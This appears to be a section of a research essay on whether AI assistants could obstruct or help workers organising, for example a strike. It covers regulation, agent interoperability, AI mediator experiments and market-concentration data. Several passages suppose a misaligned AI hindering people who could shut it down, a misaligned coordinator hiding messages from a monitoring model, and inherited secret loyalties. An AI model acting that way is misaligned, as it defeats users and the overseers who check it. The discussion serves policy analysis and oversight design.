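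She proposes four obligations. Users could easily change which assistant the button calls, and assistants would disclose their sources. Competing assistants could buy access to search indexes and important datasets on fair terms. Independent overseers would publish measures of compliance, such as how often answers name their sources.

These rules are deliberately light, and they would only partly help a worker looking for a staff forum. A list of sources would show her what the assistant used, but not what it left out. Being able to switch easily would probably help her more, because she could ask another assistant and compare the answers.

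In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) propose a similar rule for companies that supply models to other developers. It would forbid unreasonable discrimination between similar customers in price, speed or quality. Their main example is Windsurf, a coding start-up that lost its access to Anthropic's models after reports that OpenAI might buy it. A union that built an organising app on another company's model could lose access in the same way. The supplier could also slow the app down, which would be harder to prove than cutting it off.

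Some of these ideas have reached Congress. Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill in July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The draft would require platforms with at least 50 million US customers to admit agents that their users choose, and would require both those agents and the platforms' own to serve the user's interests (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). But the draft is about commerce, and it would leave platforms free to favour some communications over others, which is the power that matters most to people trying to organise.

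### Agreement and disagreement with the fear of a misaligned AI

People who fear a misaligned AI and people who fear its owners are worried about the same control point, and they can support many of the same precautions. Alignment audits, which look for hidden objectives in a model, could reveal an objective whether a person put it there or it arose by accident, so 80,000 Hours counts them as protection against both dangers. Using AI from several independent suppliers could help in both cases too. One danger could also follow the other. Forethought describes leaders who seize power with AI they wrongly believe to be loyal, then lose that power to the AI.

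Training an assistant to follow its developer's instructions more reliably would reassure someone who fears a misaligned AI. But if the danger comes from the company or government behind the assistant, the same training could make things worse, and an assistant that sometimes refused orders from executives or officials would be a safeguard.

A company, a government and a misaligned AI would also have different motives for obstructing people. A company mainly wants revenue, so it might hinder a campaign against itself or a protest that annoyed a government it relied on, but it would rarely care about a strike at a bakery. A government might care about opposition of any kind, and Chinese developers already have to follow the Communist Party's rules. A misaligned AI that wanted to avoid shutdown would care most about people who could shut it down. The pattern of obstruction could therefore suggest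 who was behind it. If assistants hindered a government's critics but readily helped campaigners for stricter AI laws, a misaligned AI would probably not be responsible.

The largest practical disagreement is over the state's role. Merging AI development into one government project could reduce the pressure to race and leave more time for safety, which appeals to people worried about misaligned AI. Forethought accepts those benefits but warns that the merger would increase the risk of a coup, because no competitor would be advanced enough to check the project's models for secret loyalties, and the government and army would depend on a single supplier. Ordinary regulation involves a similar trade-off. 80,000 Hours notes that closer oversight of companies could make it easier for officials to seize power.

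The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes how officials could gain influence over models without giving any orders. The US agencies able to test leading models for secret loyalties all belong to the executive branch, which also grants export licences for chips, enforces antitrust law and awards AI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Companies tested by a branch with these powers learn to anticipate what it wants. The foundation proposes giving the testing to a body that answers to Congress.

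The AI AGENT Act has a similar weakness. The Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents and could quickly curtail products that violated consumers' trust, according to *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Goodman points out that the commission has become less independent since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss its members. An administration that disliked a union's agent could pressure the people who decide whether to register it. State oversight probably reduces the danger from companies, but it may increase the danger from governments unless the overseers are independent of the officials who would benefit.

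### Courts, rivals and employees

People who worry more about misaligned AI can reply that societies have long experience of restraining companies. Courts can fine them, customers can leave and employees can expose wrongdoing. An AI with no money or career to lose might not respond to these pressures.

Courts can restrain companies, as the Google ruling shows, but usually long after the harm, which is too late to help people organizing a strike for next Tuesday. Courts may be less dependable when a government is behind the obstruction. Two US courts found that the Biden administration had probably coerced social media companies into removing posts. The Supreme Court reversed those rulings because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

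Dissatisfied customers can switch to a rival. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending on access to models fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025. They warn that even if the lead keeps changing hands, each company could still abuse its position while it leads the market. Competition also does little to stop obstruction that customers have not noticed.

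Employees are probably the best protection against hidden obstruction, because they can see how the company builds and runs the assistant. They can also hold the company to its own policies. *PowerBench* (2026) notes that some of these policies prohibit helping with illegitimate concentrations of power. But this protection weakens as AI systems take over employees' work, which is why Forethought worries about AI workforces loyal to one leader.

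The reply is therefore stronger for today's companies than for heavily automated ones. The difference between a company and an AI is also smaller than the reply suggests. A misaligned AI inside a company's product would run on computers that people controlled, at least at first, so a court order or a worried engineer could stop it by stopping the company. If AI systems had replaced most of the engineers, few people would be left inside the company to notice obstruction by either the company or the AI.

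## The view that AI agents help people organise and weaken gatekeepers

Gatekeepers already make it hard for the technicians at forty sites to organise. The technicians may use a dozen messaging services that do not carry one another's messages, and few have time to search for strangers who share their worries. Optimists argue that AI agents will find these people and pass messages between services with little effort from users, so people will organise more easily and depend less on any one platform. Most who make this argument are computer scientists and economists, usually with shopping or hiring in mind. Forethought, which has also warned of AI-enabled coups, applies it directly to coordination.

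### Translating between platforms

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) starts from the fact that online services rarely work together, even though the internet underneath them is open. Engineers have to build and maintain each connection between services. Large platforms also have a reason to refuse such connections, because users stay where their contacts are. The platforms' terms of service often forbid automated access.

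Agents make it much cheaper to connect services. Given descriptions of how two services store their data, an agent can work out which fields correspond, write code to convert one format into the other, and reuse that code. If a platform offers no interface for programs, the agent can open the website and click the buttons as a person would. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the best success rate rose from 8.87 per cent in March 2023 to 71.6 per cent in January 2026, compared with a human score of 78.24 per cent. Marro and Torr conclude that closing a platform will soon achieve little.

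Suppose technicians at two sites use different messaging services. An agent could copy messages between the services, so a technician could switch to one she trusted more without losing touch with anyone. She could also use several competing services at once (multi-homing), which makes it easier to leave any one of them.

The translation can fail, though. Marro and Torr warn that agents sometimes invent correspondences or leave out important fields without reporting an error. A call to strike, for example, would be useless without its date. They also concede that users could become locked in to agents instead of platforms. A large agent provider could use its bargaining power in the way Agranat and Gal describe, or favour services that pay it. Marro and Torr suggest several remedies, including open protocols, records of which services an agent considered, and above all open-source agents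 and models.

That concession is serious for the technicians, because an agent that carries every message between the forty sites would be a more effective chokepoint than any of the services it connects. Translation therefore weakens gatekeepers only if people can easily replace the agent that translates, and if platforms give it access, which many resist doing.

### Agreements that become worth making

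The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist largely because using markets is costly. People have to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that others keep them. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to do this work at very low cost, so that people attempt things they would not have bothered with before. For example, an agent could start negotiating for a summer rental a year and a half ahead and keep at it, because running it takes only computing power.

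Agents could also make it practical to use better methods of matching people. Some of these methods require everyone to rank thousands of options, which is too much work to do by hand. Shahidi and colleagues describe research in which crowdsourcing workers wrote down the kinds of task they liked. A language model then used those descriptions to rank a large set of tasks more accurately than people ranked a smaller set.

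Another of their examples is a job applicant who may avoid asking about maternity leave because the question could count against her. If both sides agree in advance that their agents will ask every legally permitted question, asking about leave reveals nothing about her.

A similar arrangement could help people organise a strike. Granovetter's altered crowd, which has nobody at threshold 1, stalls after one person acts. But if all hundred walked out together, each would see 99 others outside, enough for everyone. In the notation of the threshold model, F(r) = r at both r = 0.01 and r = 1. The group could sustain a full strike but can't reach one by people joining in turn. If each worker privately told an agent how many others she needed to see, the agents could pool the answers, find that a full strike would hold, and call everyone out at once.

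The workers would have to trust the count, however, and the pooled answers would show an obstructor exactly whom to target.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect drawbacks. When AI made job applications easy to write, many firms began receiving several times as many, which makes it harder to choose well. Appeals for support could multiply in the same way and become as easy to ignore. Pledges might also become less credible, because an agent can make one with no effort and one person could run many agents under false identities. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with posting fees and identity checks. These would make pledges more credible, but workers who fear dismissal may not want to prove their identity to a platform.

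Similar hopes have been disappointed before. Many economists predicted that easy comparison on the internet would eliminate price differences between sellers. It largely failed to, partly because sellers found new ways to make their offers hard to compare.

### Closed systems or an open web of agents

How much agents help people may depend on which other agents they are allowed to contact. In early 2026, economists and computer scientists at Microsoft Research contrasted "agentic walled gardens" with an open "web of agents". Few existing agents can communicate with one another, and most fit neither description well because they either serve a single company or imitate a person clicking through websites.

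In a walled garden, the company that supplies the assistant decides which agents the assistant can reach, much as the owner of an app store decides which apps people can install. The company can keep out fraudsters and compensate users when an agent makes a mistake. Meta moved towards this in March 2025 with simple agents for businesses on Facebook and Instagram, which only users of its platforms could reach. In an open web, anyone's agent could contact anyone else's. Assistants would work like browsers and businesses' agents like websites, but companies and governments would have to agree on standards and on ways to find agents and decide which to trust.

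In a walled garden, the supplier could keep a union's agent out, and a technician might have separate assistants for work and private life that could not coordinate. On an open web, the supplier could not block the union's agent, but technicians would still need a way to find it. If most people relied on one directory, its owner could leave the agent out or rank it below agents whose owners paid. The Microsoft researchers expect some form of paid ranking wherever a few services dominate discovery.

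Open protocols such as Agent2Agent make an open web technically possible, but they do not make it likely. The web was becoming more decentralised in the late 1990s, and few people then foresaw how much a handful of platforms would dominate it.

### Tools built for coordination

Forethought wants people to build tools specifically for coordination rather than rely on markets to produce the right agents. It also wants them to choose designs that help the public more than they help conspirators. It argues that small groups with clear interests often find one another more easily than everyone else does, and that tyrants have tried to limit people's networks for this reason.

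One proposal, background networking, would have a system search for useful contacts while people did other things. With a user's permission, the system would read her messages and chatbot history, build a private profile of what she wanted, and compare it with other people's profiles. It would reveal only enough for each side to decide whether to get in touch. A technician worried about something at work, for example, could find colleagues at other sites who shared her worry without posting about it anywhere.

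AI delegates would then negotiate for people. A delegate would interview its user, exchange offers through a neutral mediator, and return with a proposal or further questions. The mediator could receive each side's private limits without revealing them to the other. It could not remove every incentive to lie, but Forethought hopes to make lying rarely worthwhile.

Confidential monitoring is meant for agreements that people avoid because they cannot check compliance. Suppose the data centre's operator agreed to limit what its AI system could do. An AI auditor could examine the operator's records, tell the union whether the operator had kept to the agreement, and delete the data. Forethought considers this much harder to build than the other tools, because the auditor would have to detect faked records.

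The same tools could help companies fix prices or help a small group plan a coup. The profiles would also be valuable for surveillance, and Forethought says it does not know how best to handle this. It expects businesses to adopt many of the tools before governments and large public groups do, because businesses have stronger commercial incentives. The people who find it hardest to organise might therefore get help last.

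### A misaligned layer inside the tools

In the online discussion of these proposals, one reader objected that they would create a powerful means of control. If AI systems negotiated for people, settled their disputes, monitored their agreements and held profiles of what they wanted, a misaligned or manipulated system in the middle could influence all of it.

One author agreed that the concern was significant but worried more, for now, about outsiders manipulating the tools. The author argued that many of the tools could work with models not much stronger than those available at the time, whereas a misaligned AI would have to be much more capable to scheme effectively. When the reader replied that people might need the tools most once models were that capable, the author suggested running older, cheaper models in parallel and investigating any disagreement.

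Checking summaries with an older model would help against some kinds of interference. If the main system left the date out of a summary, an older model reading the same messages would probably include it. But if the main system were misaligned and also delivered the messages, it could withhold one from both the user and the older model. The older model therefore needs a separate route to the original messages, and someone must be willing to act on any discrepancy.

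Another worry in the discussion was that clever misaligned systems might coordinate with simple, obedient ones more easily than people can. The author accepted that serious misalignment would be a problem if nobody was watching for it. The author's answer is therefore strongest for tools that people build soon on models they understand fairly well, and weaker if everyone upgrades to the newest model.

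### Experiments with AI mediators

In the best-known experiment on AI-assisted group discussion, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). It used language models that are now several generations old. Members of a group, usually of five, privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a ranked-choice count picked the winner. Members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

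The research involved 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 groups, one participant, who had some training and was promised a bonus, wrote statements to compete with the machine's. The other participants preferred the machine's statements 56 per cent of the time. In other parts of the research, the researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. This gap grew by about eight percentage points after AI mediation. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. The revised statements also gave minority opinions somewhat more weight than their share of the group.

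These results show that an AI mediator can help people find a position they share, but not that the mediator has to be an AI. The human mediators were not professionals, and opinions converged similarly in the rounds they won. Participants also only had to endorse a paragraph, which is much easier than risking their jobs.

A mediator's designers have considerable influence over the result. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that changing the rule for counting the predicted rankings can give a minority's views more weight. They present this as a way to make mediation fairer, and they want continuous checks on the mediator. But a company or government could also choose a rule that favours the outcome it wants.

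*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit and clearer signs of influence. In the study, 879 people in groups of three divided a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities, with five minutes of live discussion in each round. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator and said they felt more included, although measures of who spoke did not improve. They also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators shifted the results.

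The two experiments differ too much for the later one to count as a failed replication. Parisi and colleagues used general-purpose models in quick live chats, whereas the Habermas Machine's developers had trained it to write statements that groups would endorse. The finding about trust is still worrying, because it suggests that people may not notice when a mediator steers them. Some may refuse to use one. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, which found that they were less willing to join a discussion if AI facilitated it.

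*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents a public platform where an AI agent interviews its user, remembers their views and joins discussions in their place while they are away. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those that followed an interview on the specific topic (average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649), though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Users could correct what their agents had said, but only 8 of 91 did.

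Low and colleagues also found that the statements agents most readily recognised as their own tended to be vague. Naming a person, a method or a deadline made a statement more useful but somewhat reduced its support. This is a problem for organisers because a call to strike, for example, has to name a day.

### One agent for everyone or one each

The optimistic view usually assumes that each person has her own agent. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared that arrangement with a single agent, the coordinator, that served everyone. They tested up to five frontier models on 77 scenarios in which simulated users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. Teams of separate agents did worse in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5, and with the separate agents able to message one another, the averages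 in three of them were:

| Shared resource | Measure | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Code queue | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar, with each patient's details spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |

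In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request about the group's order or booking, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

This happened because some agents did nothing and others acted before reading requests, problems familiar to strike organisers. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group orders, other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases had it reached that agent's working context by the time the agent committed. A strike could fail in the same way if a worker's agent accepted a Tuesday shift before reading the message that the strike was on Tuesday.

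These results could favour centralisation even if nobody wanted to control anyone. If people do better when they all use the same agent, they have a reason to choose it, and so do employers and platforms that want fewer mistakes. Large agents would gain this advantage on top of their bargaining power. But an agent coordinating everyone would know their plans and decide whose requests to act on. It could stop a group from acting together without blocking any messages between its members.

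The case for a single coordinator is weaker than the averages suggest, because some fairly simple changes greatly helped agents working separately. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success across all scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, well above the coordinator's 84.3. For the computing budget, adding a team lead helped at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice. In the group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran the failures with a rule that an agent had to read its pending messages before checking out, and 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs then succeeded. Someone still has to appoint the lead or enforce the rule, but this doesn't require one agent to act for everyone.

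The scenarios also differ from a strike because their users compete for something scarce, whereas each extra striker makes the strike safer for the others. Paliskara and colleagues did not compare either arrangement with people organising for themselves, so the results cannot show whether agents help or hinder people overall.

Sharing one agent creates its own problems. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted, and violated users' privacy more as conversations went on. If the workers and their manager shared an agent, it might tell the manager which workers had promised to walk out.

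## How concentrated the use of AI assistants has become since 2024

Since 2024, people have come to use AI assistants much more and have spread that use over more companies. The amount of use and its concentration are separate matters for the technicians at forty sites. If nearly all of them sent messages through one assistant, a single company could interfere with most of what they said to each other, but the number of assistants would hardly matter if they used them only for recipes.

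### Why two estimates of ChatGPT's share conflict

Two estimates of ChatGPT's share in 2026 differ widely, one based on users and the other on sessions. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports figures from Sensor Tower, which tracks app and website use. At the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4 per cent of AI assistant users, Gemini 27.7 per cent and Claude 10.3 per cent. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate by Graphite, a marketing agency, that ChatGPT had more than 81 per cent of sessions across six chatbots in September and that no rival reached 10 per cent.

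The first estimate, from Sensor Tower (2026), counts unique users across apps and the web, so someone who opens ChatGPT once a month counts as much as someone who opens it every hour. People who use several assistants are probably counted once for each. ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. Dividing each number by that assistant's share gives about 2.4 billion, which appears to be the sum of the assistants' separate audiences. *Beyond Search* (Firullo, 2026) found that about 40 per cent of the chatbot users in a study of browsing behaviour used more than one chatbot.

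The second estimate counts sessions, or occasions of use. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, an earlier report in the same series, explains that the agency chose sessions because it could not correct for people who use several products. ChatGPT scores higher on this measure because its users return more often. Dividing its 61.35 billion sessions in September by its number of users in May gives about 55 sessions per user a month, while Gemini's users averaged fewer than 12. ChatGPT gained users over the summer, so its true figure is probably lower than 55, but the gap is easily wide enough to explain most of the conflict between the two estimates.

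The definition of a session may widen it further. A website visit ends after 30 minutes without activity, whereas an app session lasts only while the app is open and in use. Someone who checks ChatGPT three times in ten minutes could therefore add three sessions on her phone but only one visit on her laptop. Phones accounted for 83 per cent of the worldwide use in Graphite's earlier report. The agency had checked the website data against several sites' own records but could not check the app data. On websites alone, ChatGPT's share was 56.6 per cent in October, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026).

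Measuring time spent gives a result between the two. Huang (2026) reports in *State of AI 2026* that ChatGPT's users spend about 215 minutes a month with it, Gemini's about 100 and Claude's about 120. Multiplying each figure by the assistant's number of users would give ChatGPT roughly 71 per cent of the total time spent on the three.

Both estimates miss much of the use of assistants built into other products. The session count covers only ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek, which leaves out Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. In the user count, Tech Digest puts Meta AI below 5 per cent. But Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* reports that in February 2026, 17 per cent of US adults said they ever used Copilot and 14 per cent Meta AI, compared with 44 per cent for ChatGPT and 24 per cent for Gemini. Many people come across Copilot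 in Windows or Office, and Meta AI in WhatsApp or Instagram, without opening a separate app.

Google's position is the hardest to measure. In February its chief executive said Gemini had more than 750 million monthly users (Fortune, 2026), well above the 662 million that Sensor Tower estimated three months later. Google also puts written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* that they appear on nearly four in ten US searches. People who read these summaries are using AI to find information, but neither user figure appears to count them. The Decoder adds that Google can steer people to Gemini through Android and its search engine.

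In judging the risk of obstruction, the session count is probably the better measure of how much conversation passes through one company, and the user count is probably the better measure of how many people already have an alternative on their phones.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often summarise a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. With shares s₁, s₂ and so on in per cent,

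H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten companies with equal shares score 1,000. In the user count, the squares of the three largest shares add up to about 3,030 (46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3²). The other assistants each have less than 5 per cent, so together they add at most about 75. In the session count, ChatGPT's 81 per cent contributes about 6,560, and its five rivals add between roughly 70 and 180.

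| What the measure counts | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who ever use each chatbot (Pew), rescaled to total 100% | February 2026 | 38% | 21% | 5% | 2,310 |
| Users of apps and websites (Sensor Tower) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3,030–3,100 |
| Website visits, seven chatbots (Momentic) | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 3,960–4,000 |
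| App and website sessions, six chatbots (Graphite) | September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | 6,630–6,740 |

Under the merger guidelines that US authorities adopted in December 2023, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Every row exceeds that threshold, including the Pew survey, which gives the most weight to assistants that people use only occasionally. But the guidelines are for judging mergers, and a high score does not show that a company has done anything wrong or that its customers can't switch.

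The index bears more directly on coordination when it is divided by 10,000, which gives the chance that two users picked at random have the same assistant, if each has only one. For technicians, that chance would be about three in ten based on the user count and about two in three based on the session count.

An obstructor, however, needs to control only one assistant in a conversation, either the sender's or the recipient's. If 46.4 per cent of technicians used ChatGPT and the rest used something else, 71 per cent of random pairs would include at least one ChatGPT user. If 81 per cent used it, 96 per cent of pairs would. So a company with less than half the users could still have access to most conversations, provided people sent and read their messages through its assistant. Real pairs are also not random, since technicians at one site may all have the assistant their employer bought.

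### ChatGPT's share since 2024

ChatGPT's share has fallen on all three measures that cover more than one date, though the session series starts late and changes its basis.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 65.3% (December 2024) | 52.8% (December 2025) | 46.4% (May 2026) |
| Website visits | about 76% (June 2025) | about 52% (May 2026) | 56.6% (October 2026) |
| Sessions | – | 89.4% (October–December 2025) | over 81% (September 2026) |

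The longest series is the user count, which Digital Applied (2026) takes from Sensor Tower. In December 2024, ChatGPT's share alone would have added about 4,260 to the index. By May 2026, the index for the whole market was at most about 3,100, so concentration clearly fell.

Salience, a marketing agency, took the website figures for June 2025 and May 2026 from the data company Similarweb. ChatGPT's share then partly recovered, reaching 57.4 per cent in September 2026 before falling slightly in October. The later figures may not cover exactly the same websites as the earlier ones, but the recovery is a reason not to assume that the earlier decline will continue at the same rate.

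The fall in sessions is the least certain. Graphite's 2025 figure covered five services, and by September 2026 Graphite had added DeepSeek. This addition would explain the entire drop if DeepSeek had 9.4 per cent of all sessions, which is barely possible because no rival reached 10 per cent. Some of the drop is probably real, because Claude and Gemini both gained sessions over the year.

Huang attributes much of Gemini's growth to its integration with Android and Google's other services. Claude's share of US users rose from 4.4 to nearly 14 per cent in the year to May 2026. Some of that increase came in March, when many people removed ChatGPT from their phones after Anthropic declined an agreement with the US Department of War and OpenAI made one.

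ChatGPT has kept growing even as it has lost market share. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million in February 2026 and 1.2 billion in late September, according to TechnologyChecker's *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026*. A hidden flaw in ChatGPT would therefore affect more people now than in 2024, but a smaller share of assistant users. Most use is still concentrated in a few large companies. In early 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the time people spent in assistant apps.

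### Several apps, one model

Market shares of assistants can understate concentration, because several assistants may run on one company's model. Suppose five messaging apps each have a fifth of the technicians. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares, is 2,000 for the apps. If four of the apps buy their model from one supplier and the fifth uses another, the index for models is 80² + 20², or 6,800. A technician who switched apps because she distrusted the first might still be using the same model.

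*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent AI agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat applications, five worked through a browser or directly on a device, and 13 automated tasks for businesses. Almost all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The main exceptions were agents from Chinese developers, who run their own models. Staufer and colleagues warn that a price rise, outage or fault in one of these model families could affect many products at once.

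Some of the agents depend more on a single model supplier than others. Nine of the 30 let customers choose between models from different companies. HubSpot's Breeze, which builds agents for businesses, supports only OpenAI's models. A union using one of the nine could switch suppliers without replacing its software, but a HubSpot customer could not.

The finding shows that the 30 agents are far from being 30 independent alternatives, but the index does not measure how much each model family is used. Staufer and colleagues selected general-purpose products that were well known or came from large or otherwise significant developers, and they counted a little-used agent the same as ChatGPT. They also changed the selection rules after their 2024 edition, so comparing the two editions cannot show whether the model layer has become more concentrated.

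Apple is the largest case of an assistant built on a competitor's model. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini and would power future features, including a more personal version of Siri. An iPhone user who avoided Google's assistant could then be using a model based on Gemini whenever she spoke to Siri, but she would not be counted as a Gemini user in market-share figures.

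This gives Google less power over her than it would have if she used Gemini itself. Apple said that the features would continue to run on its devices and its private cloud servers, so Apple would have a way to read her request to pay the strike fund or to stop that particular payment, but Google would have no obvious way to do either. But if Gemini had picked up a hidden tendency in training, such as playing down news of strikes, Siri might inherit it unless Apple's own training or testing removed it. Misalignment or a secret loyalty could spread this way, whereas a company would need access to the traffic to censor individual messages.

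### How much people rely on assistants

OECD.AI's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026) estimates that average use across the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly wealthy countries, rose from about 18 per cent of the population in January 2025 to 28 per cent in January 2026. In Singapore the share reached 63 per cent. People aged 65 and over used the chatbots much less, at about 8 per cent, which matters for any campaign that depends on retired members. The estimates are based on visits to the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so they miss people who use only the apps.

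People are also spending more time using AI assistants. The average website visit lengthened from about 4.5 minutes in mid-2024 to over 5.5 minutes in early 2026. Sensor Tower projected in June that people would spend 36 billion hours in generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier.

Growth has been less even than these totals suggest. EconoTimes reports that ChatGPT's sessions were largely flat from July 2025 to June 2026 and then began to rise again. PYMNTS's *AI Isn't a Tool Anymore. It's Becoming the Gatekeeper* reports that about half of US adults used assistants regularly in early 2026, and that this share had levelled off. The heaviest users went from using assistants for 25 kinds of activity to 27 in three months, while other people's use did not change. Deep reliance may therefore be concentrated in a minority. If the organisers of a strike belong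 to that minority, obstruction by their assistants could affect the strike even if most of their colleagues barely use assistants.

Hours and visits are an imperfect guide to dependence. Someone who spends an evening asking ChatGPT about films has delegated less than someone whose agent deletes one email without telling them. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that evidence on how intensively people use these systems is limited. Asking whether the assistant advises or acts at each of the four steps of organising is a more useful way to judge the risk to coordination.

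### Search

People have handed over more of their searching to AI assistants than of any other activity. OpenAI researchers and academic economists classified about a million ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025. Users were asking for information or advice in 51.6 per cent of them. Graphite used that proportion to estimate that, by the end of 2025, search-like use of AI had reached 28 per cent of the volume of traditional search worldwide and 17 per cent in the United States. The estimate is an upper bound, since many of these messages were requests for advice that nobody would have typed into a search engine. Graphite also sells services that help companies appear in AI answers, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

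*Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the updated study had dropped its comparison with search engines as unreliable. People mostly use assistants alongside search engines, not in place of them. Visits to search engines had not fallen by early 2026, and Constantin reports that 95 per cent of ChatGPT users still used Google. But a person who checks ChatGPT's answer on Google may now read an AI Overview there, so her second source is often another assistant.

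ChatGPT does not always search the web before it answers. MediaPost's *Search fills the gaps for AI chat* cites research by the marketing-software company Semrush, which found that the share of sessions with web search enabled varied between 15 and 66.3 per cent from October 2024 to February 2026. If a worker asks about a staff forum that opened last week and ChatGPT does not search, it answers from older material.

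An update to ChatGPT in May 2026 shows how much web traffic one company can now redirect. Before the update on 7 May, about 25 per cent of the visits that AI systems sent to websites went to a home page. Three weeks later the figure was nearly 60 per cent, Salience reports, although the websites had done nothing to cause it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to hide anything, but a similar change could send a technician looking for the date of her union's vote to the union's home page instead of the page with the date.

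All this is advice in the sense that the person decides what to do next, although she cannot see what an answer left out.

### Messages and meetings

In the same set of ChatGPT messages, 34.6 per cent were requests for the assistant to do something, such as rewrite an email or produce a project timeline. This is the closest figure to a measure of how much communication people delegate, but it is a poor one because it includes requests for computer code and images and does not show whether anyone sent the email. A worker who asks for a politer draft and reads it before sending it still controls the message.

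Staufer and colleagues found six business platforms whose agents can start when an email arrives or a database changes, and then finish the task with no person involved. For 21 of the 30 agents, they also found no documented default practice of telling users or outsiders that they are dealing with an AI. A technician who wrote to a colleague might therefore receive a reply from an agent without knowing it. These findings describe what the products can do. Neither they nor the counts of users, sessions and hours measure how many messages agents send, sort or hold back, which would be the most important number for the data-centre workers.

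The use of AI assistants for scheduling is even harder to measure. Seven of the 30 agents advertise tasks such as filling in forms, ordering and booking, but this is weak evidence that people use them for those tasks, and booking a restaurant differs from arranging a meeting among a hundred people. OpenAI's classification has no separate category for scheduling. It may count both someone who asks for a list of possible times and someone whose agent accepts the invitation as asking the assistant to do something.

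### Purchases and payments

There is better data on shopping, but most of it counts visits that begin with an assistant's suggestion. Huang reports that in early 2026 just over 0.35 per cent of all visits to home and garden shops and to sports shops came from generative AI. For Walmart and Target, which have connected their shops to AI assistants, the share was more than 1.5 per cent. The share has risen in every main retail category since late 2024 but remains small.

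Retailers' own assistants may have more influence. Amazon shoppers who use its assistant, Rufus, are nearly twice as likely to buy. This does not show that Rufus persuades them, because people who already intend to buy a product have more reason to ask about it.

For payments, it matters whether the person approves them. The agent version of ChatGPT asks before completing a purchase. Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, carries on once it has an instruction, and Staufer and colleagues found that users could not easily intervene until it finished. Their five-level scale of autonomy puts ordinary chat at the lower levels and browser agents at the top, where the user only observes. With a payment to a strike fund, an agent that asks first can still refuse to pay, but the worker has a chance to see any change to the amount or recipient.

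None of these figures measures the proportion of purchases that agents completed without approval. Rondina and colleagues judged that task-executing agents were still at an early stage in August 2026. That judgement, these figures and the small referral shares suggest that people in Western countries mostly take advice from assistants and then pay for things themselves.

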